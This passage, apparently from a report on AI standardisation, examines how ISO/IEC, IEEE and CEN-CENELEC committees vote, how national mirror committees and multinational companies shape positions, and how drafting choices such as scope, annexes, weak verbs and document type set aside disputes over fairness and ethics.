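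Votes from outside the participating members visibly changed the figures for ISO/IEC 29500, a standard for office documents based on Microsoft's file formats. It failed its first vote in September 2007. The national bodies then met to deal with the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. According to Quality Digest, 75 per cent of the participating members ended up in favour, while only 14 per cent of all the national bodies' votes were negative.

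Abstentions can also change the result. A draft that fails at 22 to 8 passes at 22 to 7 if one objector abstains. A draft that passes at 23 to 7 fails if three supporters abstain, because seven noes out of 27 votes are 25.9 per cent, which is over the 25 per cent limit. ISO and IEC encourage a national body to abstain if it lacks expert input or if its own members cannot agree, and a ballot form from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22 (2025) has separate marks for the two reasons. If employers and unions in one country are deadlocked over what fair hiring means, their national body may abstain and leave the decision to countries with a settled position.

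### Appeals

A country that loses in SC 42 can appeal against the decision to JTC 1 within eight weeks. If JTC 1 rejects the appeal, the country can go to the technical management board and then to the council board, whose decision is final. It may argue that the committee broke the rules or that it acted against the interests of international trade or of "such public factors as safety, health or environment". Fairness and human rights are not listed, though the wording could cover them.

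The conditions are stricter for appeals about proposals and drafts. ISO and IEC consider these only if they involve "questions of principle" or if the text could damage the organisations' reputation. The Directives do not settle whether "questions of principle" include moral ones, such as the meaning of fairness, though the objecting country would no doubt argue that they do. The committee can continue its work during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. Only national bodies can appeal, so a trade union or consumer organisation would have to find one to appeal on its behalf.

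### The IEEE ballot

IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires voters to state their relationship to the standard, for example as producers, users or people with a general interest. No category may make up more than a third of the balloting group. In a ballot on hiring software, the vendors could not pass a text alone, but they could block one if they held a third of the votes and voted together, because approval takes 75 per cent. The categories reflect people's jobs and interests more than their moral views, so a balanced group of vendors, employers and academics might still contain hardly anyone who shares the objecting country's idea of fairness.

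At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and the vote is invalid if 30 per cent or more of the returned ballots are abstentions. If 40 members return ballots and 12 of them abstain, the other 28 cannot adopt the standard even if they all vote yes. Of the members who vote yes or give reasons for voting no, at least 75 per cent must vote yes. With 30 such votes, 22 to 8 fails and 23 to 7 passes, as under the ISO and IEC rules when only participating members vote.

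IEEE differs more in how it treats people who vote no. These voters can mark which comments must be satisfied before they will change their vote. A comment resolution group then accepts, revises or rejects each comment and explains any change or refusal. This group is the working group or a part of it, so the people who wrote a clause may also answer the objection to it. The IEEE SA (2025) guidelines let the group reject a comment because it disagrees with the comment, because the comment is out of scope, or because the group cannot reach consensus on a change.

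The objection then goes back to the whole balloting group. Each voter receives the exact comment, the objector's name and the reply, and may change their vote, so a lone objector with a good argument has another chance to win over the rest. If the new round produces new negative comments within its scope, IEEE holds another round. But once the text has 75 per cent approval, voters can comment only on changed or affected passages and on unresolved objections. Nobody can prolong the process indefinitely, and IEEE cites "an obligation to the majority" to publish quickly. The unresolved negative votes go to a review committee along with the reasons and replies.

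People outside the balloting group can comment during a 60-day public review but cannot vote. The appeals procedure is little help to anyone who objects to a standard's content, because appeal officers are supposed to send technical complaints back to the comment process and "ethical issues" to the committees that deal with participants' conduct. A member who believes a standard's definition of fairness is immoral would have to raise that as a comment on the text.

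### Weighted votes in Europe

In ISO and IEC votes, Malta's objection counts as much as India's. CEN and CENELEC, the parent organisations of JTC 21, give more weight to large countries. Under the rules in CEN-CENELEC (2026), a CEN standard needs 55 per cent of the votes, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the voting countries' combined population. A CENELEC standard needs a simple majority of the votes and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. If only the 27 EU countries voted on a CEN standard, Germany, France and Italy could block it even if the other 24 were in favour, because the three have about 47 per cent of the EU's population.

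For standards that the European Commission has requested, as it has for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for only the "Blue-type" members, essentially those from the EU and the European Economic Area. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, a text that the Blue-type members approve passes even if the full membership has rejected it, so objectors from elsewhere in Europe can argue against it but cannot vote it down. If the Blue-type members reject a text that the full membership supports, the technical committee and the technical board look for a solution, and the Blue-type members have the last word.

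### Moral objections in technical form

ISO and IEC require technical comments at the two votes that decide whether a standard is published, but they do not require the objector to supply new text. At IEEE, someone who votes no should also propose changes specific enough to show what wording would change the vote to yes. Under the guidelines, the lack of a proposal is not sufficient reason to reject a comment.

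The country that objects to the 80 per cent clause can therefore put its case in several ways. If it writes that fairness means the same test for everyone, the committee can do little but agree or disagree, and the manager may ask whether the comment is technical at all. If it writes that the ratio is unreliable for small groups, it has a stronger technical case, since among ten applicants one more success raises the selection rate by ten percentage points. It could also propose replacing "shall" with "should". The committee might respond to the point about small groups by exempting employers with few applicants. It would then record the comment as accepted, although the disagreement about what fairness means would remain.

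There are still good reasons for the requirement. It stops a country from blocking a safety limit merely because its manufacturers dislike the limit, and it tells the other members what might satisfy an objector. Some moral objections can also be restated as technical ones without losing anything. A country that considers missed melanomas especially bad can propose a lower cut-off for biopsies. The requirement works worst for someone who thinks that software should not select job applicants at all, because no change to the wording would satisfy them. The best time to raise that objection is the vote on the proposal, when any justification counts. But the members may have only an outline then, and many will not yet know what the standard would permit.

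Readers cannot tell from SC 42's terse resolutions how often members present moral objections as technical ones. At a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to hold a ballot on a new Technical Specification, a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained. The objectors may have doubted that the committee should write about ethics, or they may just have thought that the template was not ready. If 30 members had voted in that ballot under the current threshold, the two objectors would have needed nine others to vote with them to stop the project.

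## Who forms the national positions

The countries that objected to SC 42's ethics template, or abstained, formed those positions in their national mirror committees. Members may include software vendors, academics, trade unionists and civil servants. They can disagree about values as sharply as countries do, but each committee must send SC 42 a single position. A committee's membership therefore affects which views other countries hear.

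### Joining a mirror committee

Some mirror committees belong to the national body, as at AFNOR and BSI, while others have a separate host. ANSI (2025) lists INCITS, a committee for information technology standards, as administrator of the group that forms the US position in SC 42. In Japan, the host is ITSCJ, part of the country's information processing society.

Membership usually depends on where an organisation operates, not on who owns it. INCITS's *DPP Membership*, which sets the rules for a sister group on digital product passports, opens that group to American companies and residents, public authorities at every level and the US branches of foreign companies. The participants listed in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* include Microsoft, IBM and Lockheed Martin, but also Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories and Nokia's American arm. An expert Gornet interviewed said that national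 bodies in Europe make their own rules, but that speaking the language of the meetings is usually enough to join.

An expert's employer normally pays an annual fee to the national body. Academics and small businesses are exempt, although some of Gornet's interviewees struggled to get the exemption. Time is often a bigger obstacle than the fee. One expert spent about 300 hours a year on a single working group, and the standards bodies do not pay for that time, so an academic may have to do the work in the evenings. In *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, a member of a non-profit recalls waiting nine months for access to the documents. Claes-Mikael Ståhl of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complains in Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* (2024) that unions lack the resources to follow the work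 and are often outvoted, although they may represent millions of workers.

People outside the committee can comment on a European draft only during the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country with an interest in the standard may send in comments without joining the national body. They have no vote, though, and the enquiry opens only after the experts have finished their draft.

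### From many comments to one vote

AFNOR's members follow different working groups, so they meet online about once a month to report to each other, agree on comments and vote on drafts. Gornet, who joined in January 2023, adds that the French set up small task forces, in which the experts most interested in a subject prepare a position for the others to consider. An expert who misses the task force may find that a proposal already has several supporters by the monthly meeting.

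Every few months a head of delegation takes the agreed positions to a plenary meeting. Only heads of delegation may speak there, though they can give the floor to a colleague. When the discussion departs from what the committee prepared for, they improvise within their country's general position. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the rules forbid heads to abandon that position but leave them some freedom in how they present it. One expert in JTC 21 said a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, or support a proposal without much conviction.

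Members who lose the argument in their national committee can still ask it to submit their concern as a comment, or to abstain. If the committee refuses, the vote doesn't record their disagreement. Suppose 30 countries vote in SC 42, and each has a mirror committee of 20 people who decide by simple majority. A unanimous vote could then conceal the opposition of 9 people in each committee, or 270 of the 600 people involved. Real committees look for consensus, which makes such narrow decisions less likely.

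| Support within the mirror committees | Share of all 600 members in favour | National votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 members in all 30 countries | 60% | 30–0 | Passes |
| 11 of 20 in 23 countries, none in the other seven | 42% | 23–7 | Passes |
| All 20 in 22 countries, nine of 20 in the other eight | 85% | 22–8 | Fails |

In the first row, 240 people oppose the text, but the vote in SC 42 is unanimous. In the second row, the text passes even though most of the people involved oppose it.

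Published national records seldom supply the missing detail. In May 2023 India adopted SC 42's Technical Report on ethical and societal concerns on the recommendation of LITD 30, its AI committee. The foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023) records approval of the text "without deviations" and notes two differences in convention, one in terminology and one in decimal notation. The report notes that ideas of fairness vary across cultures and political opinions, but the foreword does not mention whether anyone on LITD 30 had a different idea of fairness. Agreement may have been easy, since the report only informs and is "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values".

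Ireland has more influence over these subjects than its single vote gives it, because it provides both the secretariat and the convenor of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Structure*, from the Irish national body NSAI, lists the group's topics but gives no Irish position on any of them. The US group's annual report for 2024 might contain more, but INCITS's *AI* marks it "restricted access".

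### Sixteen accounts from JTC 21

Interviews fill some of these gaps. Between April and October 2024, Gornet and Hélène Herman, a doctoral student in sociology, interviewed 16 members of JTC 21, whom they chose from large technology companies, small firms, universities, research institutes, consumer groups and public authorities. The interviews covered the same themes and lasted from 30 minutes to three hours. Gornet, who had also attended meetings of a JTC 21 working group since June 2023, analysed the transcripts and identified the experts only by number. The interviews are evidence of what can happen in the committee, but 16 people are too few to show how often it happens or how common an opinion is. Gornet also suspects that the experts agreed to talk mainly to defend their positions.

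The experts did not agree on what consensus means. One called it "systemic acceptability", and another a "lack of a sustained opposition", which is close to the official definition. Two put the necessary support at around two-thirds or 70 per cent, although the definition contains no number. Some thought an objector needed good reasons, while others believed a large company could stop a proposal more or less at will. ISO and IEC deny objectors a veto, but an editor who thinks one company can block a clause may remove it before anybody tests the rule.

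Much of the agreement forms outside the meetings. "Everything is decided at the coffee break", one expert said, and the plenary then confirms it. Another described an "exchange of favours" that can make it hard to understand why a project failed. Small companies and small countries combine against larger opponents, and civil society experts share strategy with academics and small firms. These alliances shift because people who agree on one point may oppose each other on the next. If a country drops its objection to a definition of bias in return for support elsewhere, the minutes will show agreement even though nobody in that country has changed their mind about the definition.

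Industry and its critics shared some of the resistance to ethics standards as "too normative", but for different reasons. An industry expert told Gornet that people in information technology consider ethics too intangible to standardise, so they expect little from the projects, though they don't reject them. A representative of consumer interests opposed standardising fundamental rights, arguing that rights are a matter for democratically adopted law, but was willing to standardise the conditions under which the use of AI respects those rights. The two would probably vote alike on a standard that tried to define a right, but differently on one that required a company to show how it had protected people.

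Low attendance may harm ethics projects more than opposition does. JTC 21 has drafts on the competence of professional AI ethicists and on assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights. Gornet found that experts were prioritising the standards the European Commission had requested for the AI Act, and that other working groups struggled to attract people. A committee can therefore put off a question about values for years without deciding to.

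### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to take part or whom others described as taking part. It also analysed the few national committees that publish their membership.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
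|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| AFNOR's AI committee | — | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI's AI committee | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% (two people) |
| Dutch AI committee | 52 | 58% | — | — |

The count for JTC 21 is incomplete, since the Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. However, consultants who sell advice on standards have more incentive to do so than civil servants, because advertising their involvement brings them customers.

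Gornet had a better source for one part of JTC 21, the official list of the 218 people registered in its working group on foundational and societal aspects. France had 49 of them, Germany 25, the United Kingdom 20 and Italy 13. Three-quarters came from private organisations, but she counts consumer groups and trade unions as private, so this figure overstates the presence of business. She also found that nearly a third came from multinational companies alone, which is more informative.

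The European Commission has given two different replies to such figures. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority, called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and added that civil society was better represented than in other work on product safety. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that, according to a survey JTC 21 had begun in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The second reply gives no response rate for the survey and does not define "independent".

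Of the 143 members Corporate Europe Observatory identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. Business has a majority of 55 per cent if the consultants count as business, but only 38 per cent if they all count as independent. The right classification depends on who pays the consultants, and they don't have to disclose their clients.

The official records cannot settle whether JTC 21's membership is balanced. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also commits participants not to reveal others' identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission had tolerated this secrecy and an unbalanced membership. The Ombudsman's case record, *How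 the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2025), shows that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. That outcome concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish whether the committee is balanced.

Headcounts are a rough guide to influence because most members only watch. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. One of Gornet's experts thought that about 15 people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups. In a group that small, one active trade unionist can have more influence than ten vendors who only watch. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group drafting the standard on risk management. The EU helps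 to pay for such work, but ETUC's average grant of €366,000 a year has to cover standardisation in every field.

### One company in several countries

A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national body in each, as Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, explained to Corporate Europe Observatory. Where a company has no office, it may pay a consultant to speak for it, according to people who know the committee. The company can then argue for the same change in several mirror committees. If it succeeds, several countries will appear to the plenary to have reached the same conclusion independently.

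One of Gornet's interviewees remembered presenting a proposal and seeing seven people from different countries raise their hands to object within ten seconds. All seven worked for the same team leader at the same company. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory a similar story, also with seven countries and a shared manager. Since both sources are anonymous, they may be the same person, and the two reports should not count as independent evidence. But other experts told Gornet they had seen the same kind of behaviour, and Dornier, who gave her name, recalled an expert defending a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation.

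The effect is greatest where a company employee also leads the delegation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft officers regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21. One is the Irish delegation, and in February 2024 NSAI and Microsoft co-hosted a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. In SC 42, too, the country a person is listed under is a poor guide to their employer. According to the same study, its chair in January 2025 was a vice president of Huawei's research and development arm, although ISO lists him under the United States.

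A multinational with employees on national mirror committees does not necessarily control those countries' votes. If 30 countries vote in SC 42, eight noes are enough to defeat a draft, but a company with one employee in each of eight mirror committees would have to persuade each committee separately. It has a good chance in a committee where only five people, including its employee, do the work, but less in a large one with active members from universities, rival firms and government.

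People from large companies defended their role to Gornet by saying that industry supplies the innovation and much of the labour, and some experts from outside these companies agreed that the committees need them. The Commission also argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industrial expertise. One industry expert, who spoke of a "dual allegiance" to employer and country, thought the answer was intellectual honesty, but admitted this was hard when the company's instructions went against their own convictions.

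Another expert proposed treating every multinational as a separate country, with one voice and no place in the national bodies. This would make its position visible and stop it from repeating that position through several delegations. It would also deprive national committees of some of their most experienced members and might apply to small firms with an office abroad. National bodies have little reason to try it, because they depend on companies' fees.

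In 2022 the EU amended its standardisation law so that delegates of EU national bodies make the decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission wanted to prevent "undue influence of actors from outside the EU and EEA". An employee of an American company who represents a European national body satisfies this rule, so the EU has not restricted the practice that Gornet's interviewees described.

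### What governments want

Governments also influence national positions, sometimes openly. Public authorities can join mirror committees, and the European Commission has repeatedly encouraged authorities in EU countries to take part in JTC 21. The German and Australian governments have supported national roadmaps that set priorities for AI standards.

In France, promoting national industry is an explicit aim. AFNOR's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) calls standardisation an "instrument of power" for French industry. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024) describes a national platform meant to increase France's influence, promote standards "of interest to France" and involve more small firms and researchers. A mirror committee that shares these aims might vote for a strict test for bias because its members think the test is right, but it might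 cast the same vote because they know that French companies can pass the test more easily than their competitors.

An example from American policy concerns values more directly. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework listed fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and advised organisations to have a diverse team inform decisions about risk. In July 2025, under a new president, the White House's AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to have NIST revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to buy only language models that followed principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

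The instruction reflected a change of government rather than a new measurement of what AI does. Although the deletions were announced, a reader who finds no mention of misinformation in the finished risk framework cannot tell whether the subject was rejected or never considered.

A White House instruction to NIST does not bind the US group for SC 42. According to INCITS, the group's officers in 2024 came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and a smaller firm, CertientAI. Federal employees could bring the policy into such a group as members. Companies that sell to the government have a reason to avoid a standard that conflicts with the policy, but if they also sell in Europe, they have a reason to keep the discrimination tests that European customers will ask for. If the group opposed a clause on diversity, other countries would see a single negative vote. The public record might contain only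 "Objections: United States", as it did for the specification on lightweight AI systems.

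## How wording, scope and document type set a dispute aside

A country that dislikes a clause need not vote against it if the drafters find wording it can accept. On contested subjects, much of a committee's work is looking for such wording. Drafters can define a term without naming the disputed value, exclude the dispute from the document's scope, move it to an annex or weaken a verb. They can also list the rival positions without choosing between them, or publish the text as a type of document that needs fewer votes.

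### Trustworthiness as a matter of expectations

SC 42's descriptive definition of trustworthiness, the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, came from work on information technology as a whole rather than from a debate about AI. An advisory group of SC 42's parent committee proposed it in 2019 after collecting material on trustworthiness and looking for common elements (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Because the definition had to suit other branches of information technology as well as AI, the group may have left out moral words for breadth rather than to avoid an argument.

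The same definition has since appeared in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), and Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, quotes a nearly identical sentence from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's basic vocabulary. SC 42 later made its definition of "bias" more descriptive too, changing it from "favouritism" in 2020 to a "systematic difference in treatment".

Whose expectations count depends on who is a stakeholder, a term SC 42 defined in its 2020 overview of trustworthiness, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published in India as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, can be affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. SC 42 deliberately made the definition broad and noted that some stakeholders may not know that a system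 exists.

People who don't know about a system have no expectations of it. ISO/IEC TR 24368, SC 42's 2022 report on ethical and societal concerns, mentions pedestrians whom a self-driving car films as it passes. They are stakeholders, but the car cannot fail to meet expectations they never formed. One could ask what they would expect if they knew about the camera, but the definition does not require this.

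Expectations can also conflict, as the employer's and the applicant's do over a hiring tool, and the definition does not rank them. But the word "verifiable" favours expectations that are easy to test. According to a note in the 2022 vocabulary, verifiability includes measurability and proof by "objective evidence". A laboratory can measure whether a self-driving car brakes as quickly as its passengers expect much more easily than whether pedestrians feel watched.

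In the overview, SC 42 acknowledges such conflicts, saying that stakeholders may rank the characteristics of a trustworthy system differently because they hold different moral views. It names Western ethics, Buddhism, Ubuntu and Shinto as examples. It wants people to specify "who trusts whom", and hopes that a shared vocabulary will help them understand their differences and look for a resolution. The committee thus openly leaves the conflict to the stakeholders. But the 2022 vocabulary gives the definition without this discussion, and none of the four notes attached to it deals with conflicting expectations, so someone who reads only the vocabulary would not see the conflict.

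The notes list characteristics of trustworthiness, 12 in the overview and 15 in the vocabulary, including reliability, privacy and usability. Neither list includes fairness, but both are only examples. Elsewhere in the overview, SC 42 writes that trustworthiness "also implies fairness" for systems based on machine learning. It explains fairness as the absence of "inappropriate bias", which shifts the dispute to what counts as inappropriate.

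### Out of scope or in an annex

Every ISO and IEC document begins with a statement of its scope. SC 42 excludes "the specification of levels of trustworthiness" from the scope of its trustworthiness overview. A developer can learn from the document how to make a system more reliable or more private, but not how reliable or private it has to be. This is a fairly honest way to defer a question, because readers learn on the first page that the document does not answer it. But SC 42 does not use the scope statement to assign the question to anyone else.

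A committee working on this subject can choose to include levels. In April 2026, an IEEE working group approved the first draft of P8000.1, a standard that would score AI systems on technical properties, such as robustness, and on "socio-ethical properties". Comparing systems by such scores requires a rule for combining them. Suppose that one chatbot scores 9 for safety and 4 for privacy, and another scores 6 for both. The first ranks higher by average score, 6.5 against 6, but the second ranks higher if systems are judged by their lowest score. To choose a rule, a committee has to judge whether safety can make up for a loss of privacy. Because SC 42 excluded levels, its members did not have to argue about this.

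Putting a subject in an annex is a milder way to set it aside. ISO and IEC call an annex "informative" if it contains no requirements. The trustworthiness overview discusses security threats and hardware faults in its main text but puts "related work on societal issues" in a one-page informative annex after the conclusions. In an International Standard, this would separate the subject from the binding clauses. The overview is a Technical Report, which has no binding clauses, so the placement affects only how likely people are to read about societal issues.

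### Weaker verbs and "as appropriate"

A committee that cannot agree to require something with "shall" can often agree to recommend it with "should". According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 5339, an International Standard on AI applications, all stakeholders "should be made aware of AI-specific characteristics" (reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications*, 2024). Stakeholders include people whom an application affects although they neither develop nor use it, so somebody should tell pedestrians about a car that films them. But this is only a recommendation, and the passive verb leaves open who should tell them. A vendor, a city and a privacy campaigner could all accept the sentence, each assuming that the job belongs to someone else.

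"Can" is weaker still, because in ISO's drafting rules it only means that something is possible. ISO 26000, a 2010 standard on the social responsibility of organisations, recommends that an organisation obey the law everywhere it operates, even if the authorities do not enforce the law adequately. In TR 24368, SC 42 cites ISO 26000 for the same idea but turns the recommendation into a statement of possibility, which no company could object to. It writes that following the rule of law "can include" obeying unenforced laws.

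The phrase "as appropriate" weakens a sentence without changing its verb. TR 24368 lists "recourse to judicial redress as appropriate" against AI systems' decisions among the established parts of complying with the law. A civil liberties group can read this as support for a right to go to court over any serious decision, while a bank can read it as covering only cases where the law already allows a claim. The wording hides this disagreement because the text has no test for what is appropriate and names nobody to judge it.

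### An ethics report that takes no side

TR 24368 is the clearest attempt to write about values without choosing any. ISO's public description of the report repeats its disclaimer about values (ISO, 2022).

The report describes the advantages and disadvantages of three ethical frameworks. Virtue ethics specifies traits to pursue and avoid. It is flexible, but calling a system "honest" means little until someone specifies a mechanism for honesty. Utilitarianism seeks the most good and the least harm for everyone. It is intuitive, but it allows an organisation to harm some people to benefit others. Deontology judges actions by rules or duties, so it doesn't require calculating consequences, but the rules can be hard to derive and may fail in unfamiliar settings.

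These assessments are not neutral. SC 42 writes that utilitarianism "supports murder" in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which one death can prevent several others. It says the theory also supports cutting up a healthy donor to save several patients. Many utilitarians would reply that hospitals that killed donors would lose the public's trust and do more harm than good. The committee also suggests that companies list the applications they will never build, and argues that such a list has to rest on deontology because a large enough benefit could otherwise justify anything.

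The section on human rights goes further. It describes them as "fundamental moral principles to which a person is inherently entitled", which is a moral claim, though a widely accepted one. The annex summarises an article on AI research in Africa that warns against an "unquestioned but questionable assumption of universal norms" and refers to a history of outsiders imposing their values there. The article's criticism is not limited to human rights, and it may well be compatible with supporting them. But SC 42 put the claim to universality in the main text and the doubts about universal norms in an annex, without discussing how they fit together.

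The three frameworks are the ones most familiar from Western philosophy courses. Contractualism, which looks for rules that people could not reasonably reject, is missing. SC 42 mentions care ethics and social justice once without explaining them, and Buddhism and Ubuntu appear only in the annex. SC 42 does warn that the list is incomplete and says that readers can consider other frameworks.

Fourteen themes come after the frameworks, ranging from accountability to labour practices. They follow the structure of a survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which covered 36 documents on AI principles from 2016 to 2019, and include additions from ISO 26000 and elsewhere. Such a survey reflects what organisations have chosen to write down, and some parts of the world have written more than others. According to another article in the annex, the documents it examined came mostly from rich countries,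 while Africa, Central Asia and Central and South America were "very underrepresented".

SC 42 concedes that the principles within a theme "can even contradict each other", but it does not rank them. Themes can conflict too. Under privacy, the report recommends collecting only the data that a task needs, and under fairness, considering how AI affects different groups. A developer who wants to know whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority usually needs to record applicants' ethnicity, even though the tool can rank them without it. SC 42 openly leaves such conflicts to the company, suggesting that it set up a senior review body and record its decisions as precedents.

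SC 42 took its definition of equality from ISO 30415, a standard on diversity in the workplace, but changed it. The source note reads, "Removed 'outcome' from definition." The definition now refers to equality "especially in status, rights or opportunities". Whether equality requires similar outcomes is a long-standing political dispute, and the committee gave no reason for removing the word. The report still deals with outcomes in its next definition, of equity, which concerns removing avoidable differences between groups, and it mentions them in its definition of fairness. A company that wants to treat people with what the report calls "fairness, equity and equality" must still decide what to do when equal treatment leaves an avoidable gap between groups.

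The disclaimer is narrowly accurate, because SC 42 recommends no single framework and leaves most conflicts to the reader, but it is misleading more broadly because the report's selection, assessments and definitions all reflect values.

ISO lists no revision of TR 24368 in progress, but SC 42 is working on a follow-up Technical Specification, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*. ISO/IEC registered the project in September 2023, and the text reached the formal approval stage in May 2026. It is meant to guide organisations in identifying and addressing ethical concerns, whereas TR 24368 provides an overview of them. Its published scope omits TR 24368's disclaimer about values. The omission may be a matter of drafting, but it is harder to write guidance on addressing a concern without deciding what counts as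 addressing it.

### Fewer votes for weaker documents

The public record does not explain why SC 42 published its ethics overview as a Technical Report. That type suits a survey of this kind and also needs fewer votes for approval. Under the rules in force in 2022, a Technical Report needed a simple majority of the participating members who voted, and a Technical Specification needed two-thirds. An International Standard had to pass the stricter quarter test, which allowed no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be negative. If 30 participating members voted and no other country did, a Technical Report would need 16 votes in favour, a Technical Specification 20 and an International Standard 23.

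| Document type | Votes needed out of 30 | Can contain "shall" requirements |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | 23 | Yes |
| Technical Specification | 20 | Yes |
| Technical Report | 16 | No |

A committee could publish an ethics report over the objections of 14 of these 30 countries. SC 42 published Technical Reports on trustworthiness in 2020, ethical concerns in 2022 and beneficial AI in 2025, all subjects that involve values. But it also published a Technical Report collecting 124 AI use cases, which hardly anyone would dispute, so the document type alone is weak evidence of a dispute.

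The gap between the thresholds matters most when a draft fails. If the hiring standard with the 80 per cent rule gets 21 votes out of 30, it fails as an International Standard but has more than the two-thirds needed for a Technical Specification. The committee can publish it as one and keep the "shall". ISO and IEC intend this type for subjects on which agreement may come later, and committees have to review it sooner than an International Standard. The nine objecting countries have kept the rule out of an International Standard, but a large customer can still write it into a contract.

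With only 17 votes, the text could at best become a Technical Report. The drafters would then have to rewrite the rule as information, such as "some organisations compare selection rates and treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign". Countries that disagree about fairness can all accept that sentence because it is true under any definition of fairness.

### Projects that stall or disappear

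A committee can also drop a project, sometimes with little explanation. Before SC 42 existed, JTC 1 put a draft standard on the governance of trustworthy software to a vote that ran from April to July 2016. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Software trustworthiness -- Governance and management -- Specification* lists the project as deleted in January 2017 but gives no reason. JTC 1 did record why its working group on trustworthiness cancelled a planned reference architecture. The stated reason was about sequence, not values, as the group wanted to wait for ISO/IEC 31303, a document on basic concepts that was out for its enquiry vote in 2026.

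IEEE's minutes can be just as brief. At a meeting in October 2025, the committee that reviews new projects recommended withdrawing two of them, one on post-quantum cryptography, in a single motion. The minutes record that nobody had objected to the withdrawals, but they don't explain why the sponsors gave up (IEEE, 2025).

The best-documented struggle at IEEE over a value-laden project concerns P7011, a standard for rating how trustworthy news sources are. IEEE approved the project in December 2017. The plan was to use an algorithm based on open-source software to rate the factual accuracy of news stories and produce "truthfulness scorecards" for publishers. The subject is divisive, since a publisher with a low score will probably accuse the raters of bias.

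By July 2021, the working group wanted to do only part of this. Its parent committee, the Standards Committee of IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), agreed that the narrower plan fitted the original authorisation and warned that an extension would require a credible plan and a draft that was 80 per cent complete (*Meeting #32 Notes*, 2021). Only six of the committee's 15 voting members attended, too few for a formal meeting.

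A year later, the group had found a way to avoid deciding what is true. According to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #44 Minutes* (2022), the standard was about the information that a source provides, "e.g., is the earth flat?" The group had chosen several attributes as proxies for a source's trustworthiness. The minutes do not list them, but a proxy might be whether a publisher names its writers or corrects its errors. Raters can check these without judging whether any story is true, much as SC 42 can define trustworthiness without deciding what deserves trust. The weakness is also similar, because a magazine that claims the earth is flat could score well if it names its writers and corrects minor errors.

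The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #54 Minutes* (2023) show an extension for P7011 on the agenda again in May 2023. An undated IEEE page lists the project as active. These records do not show that a dispute over values delayed it. They are equally consistent with a group that could not agree on what is true and with a few volunteers who took on too much.

### Social responsibility without certificates

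ISO 26000 is evidence that a text about values can pass the strictest vote. ISO published it in 2010, after about five years of negotiation among experts from industry, government, labour, consumer organisations, other non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group of researchers and consultants. It recommends particular conduct on human rights, labour practices, the environment and community development, whereas TR 24368 mostly describes what organisations can do.

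To reach agreement on ISO 26000, the parties gave up certification of compliance. The standard contains no requirements. Under its scope statement, it is unsuitable for certification or for use in regulations and contracts, and any offer to certify a company against it would be a misuse. This removed much of what the parties had to fear. Companies did not have to worry that customers would demand another expensive certificate, and governments could accept a recommendation on labour rights without giving an auditor the power to enforce it.

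Giving up certification did not settle every argument over wording. ISO 26000, which makes recommendations, lists "personal relationships" but not sexual orientation among the grounds on which organisations should not discriminate. The phrase can be read as protecting gay employees, but readers who don't want that protection can overlook it. SC 42's TR 24368, which only informs, lists sexual orientation explicitly. This difference is what one would expect if members care most about text that someone might hold them to, but two documents written 12 years apart can't prove that weaker documents allow plainer wording.

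### Agreement without shared reasons

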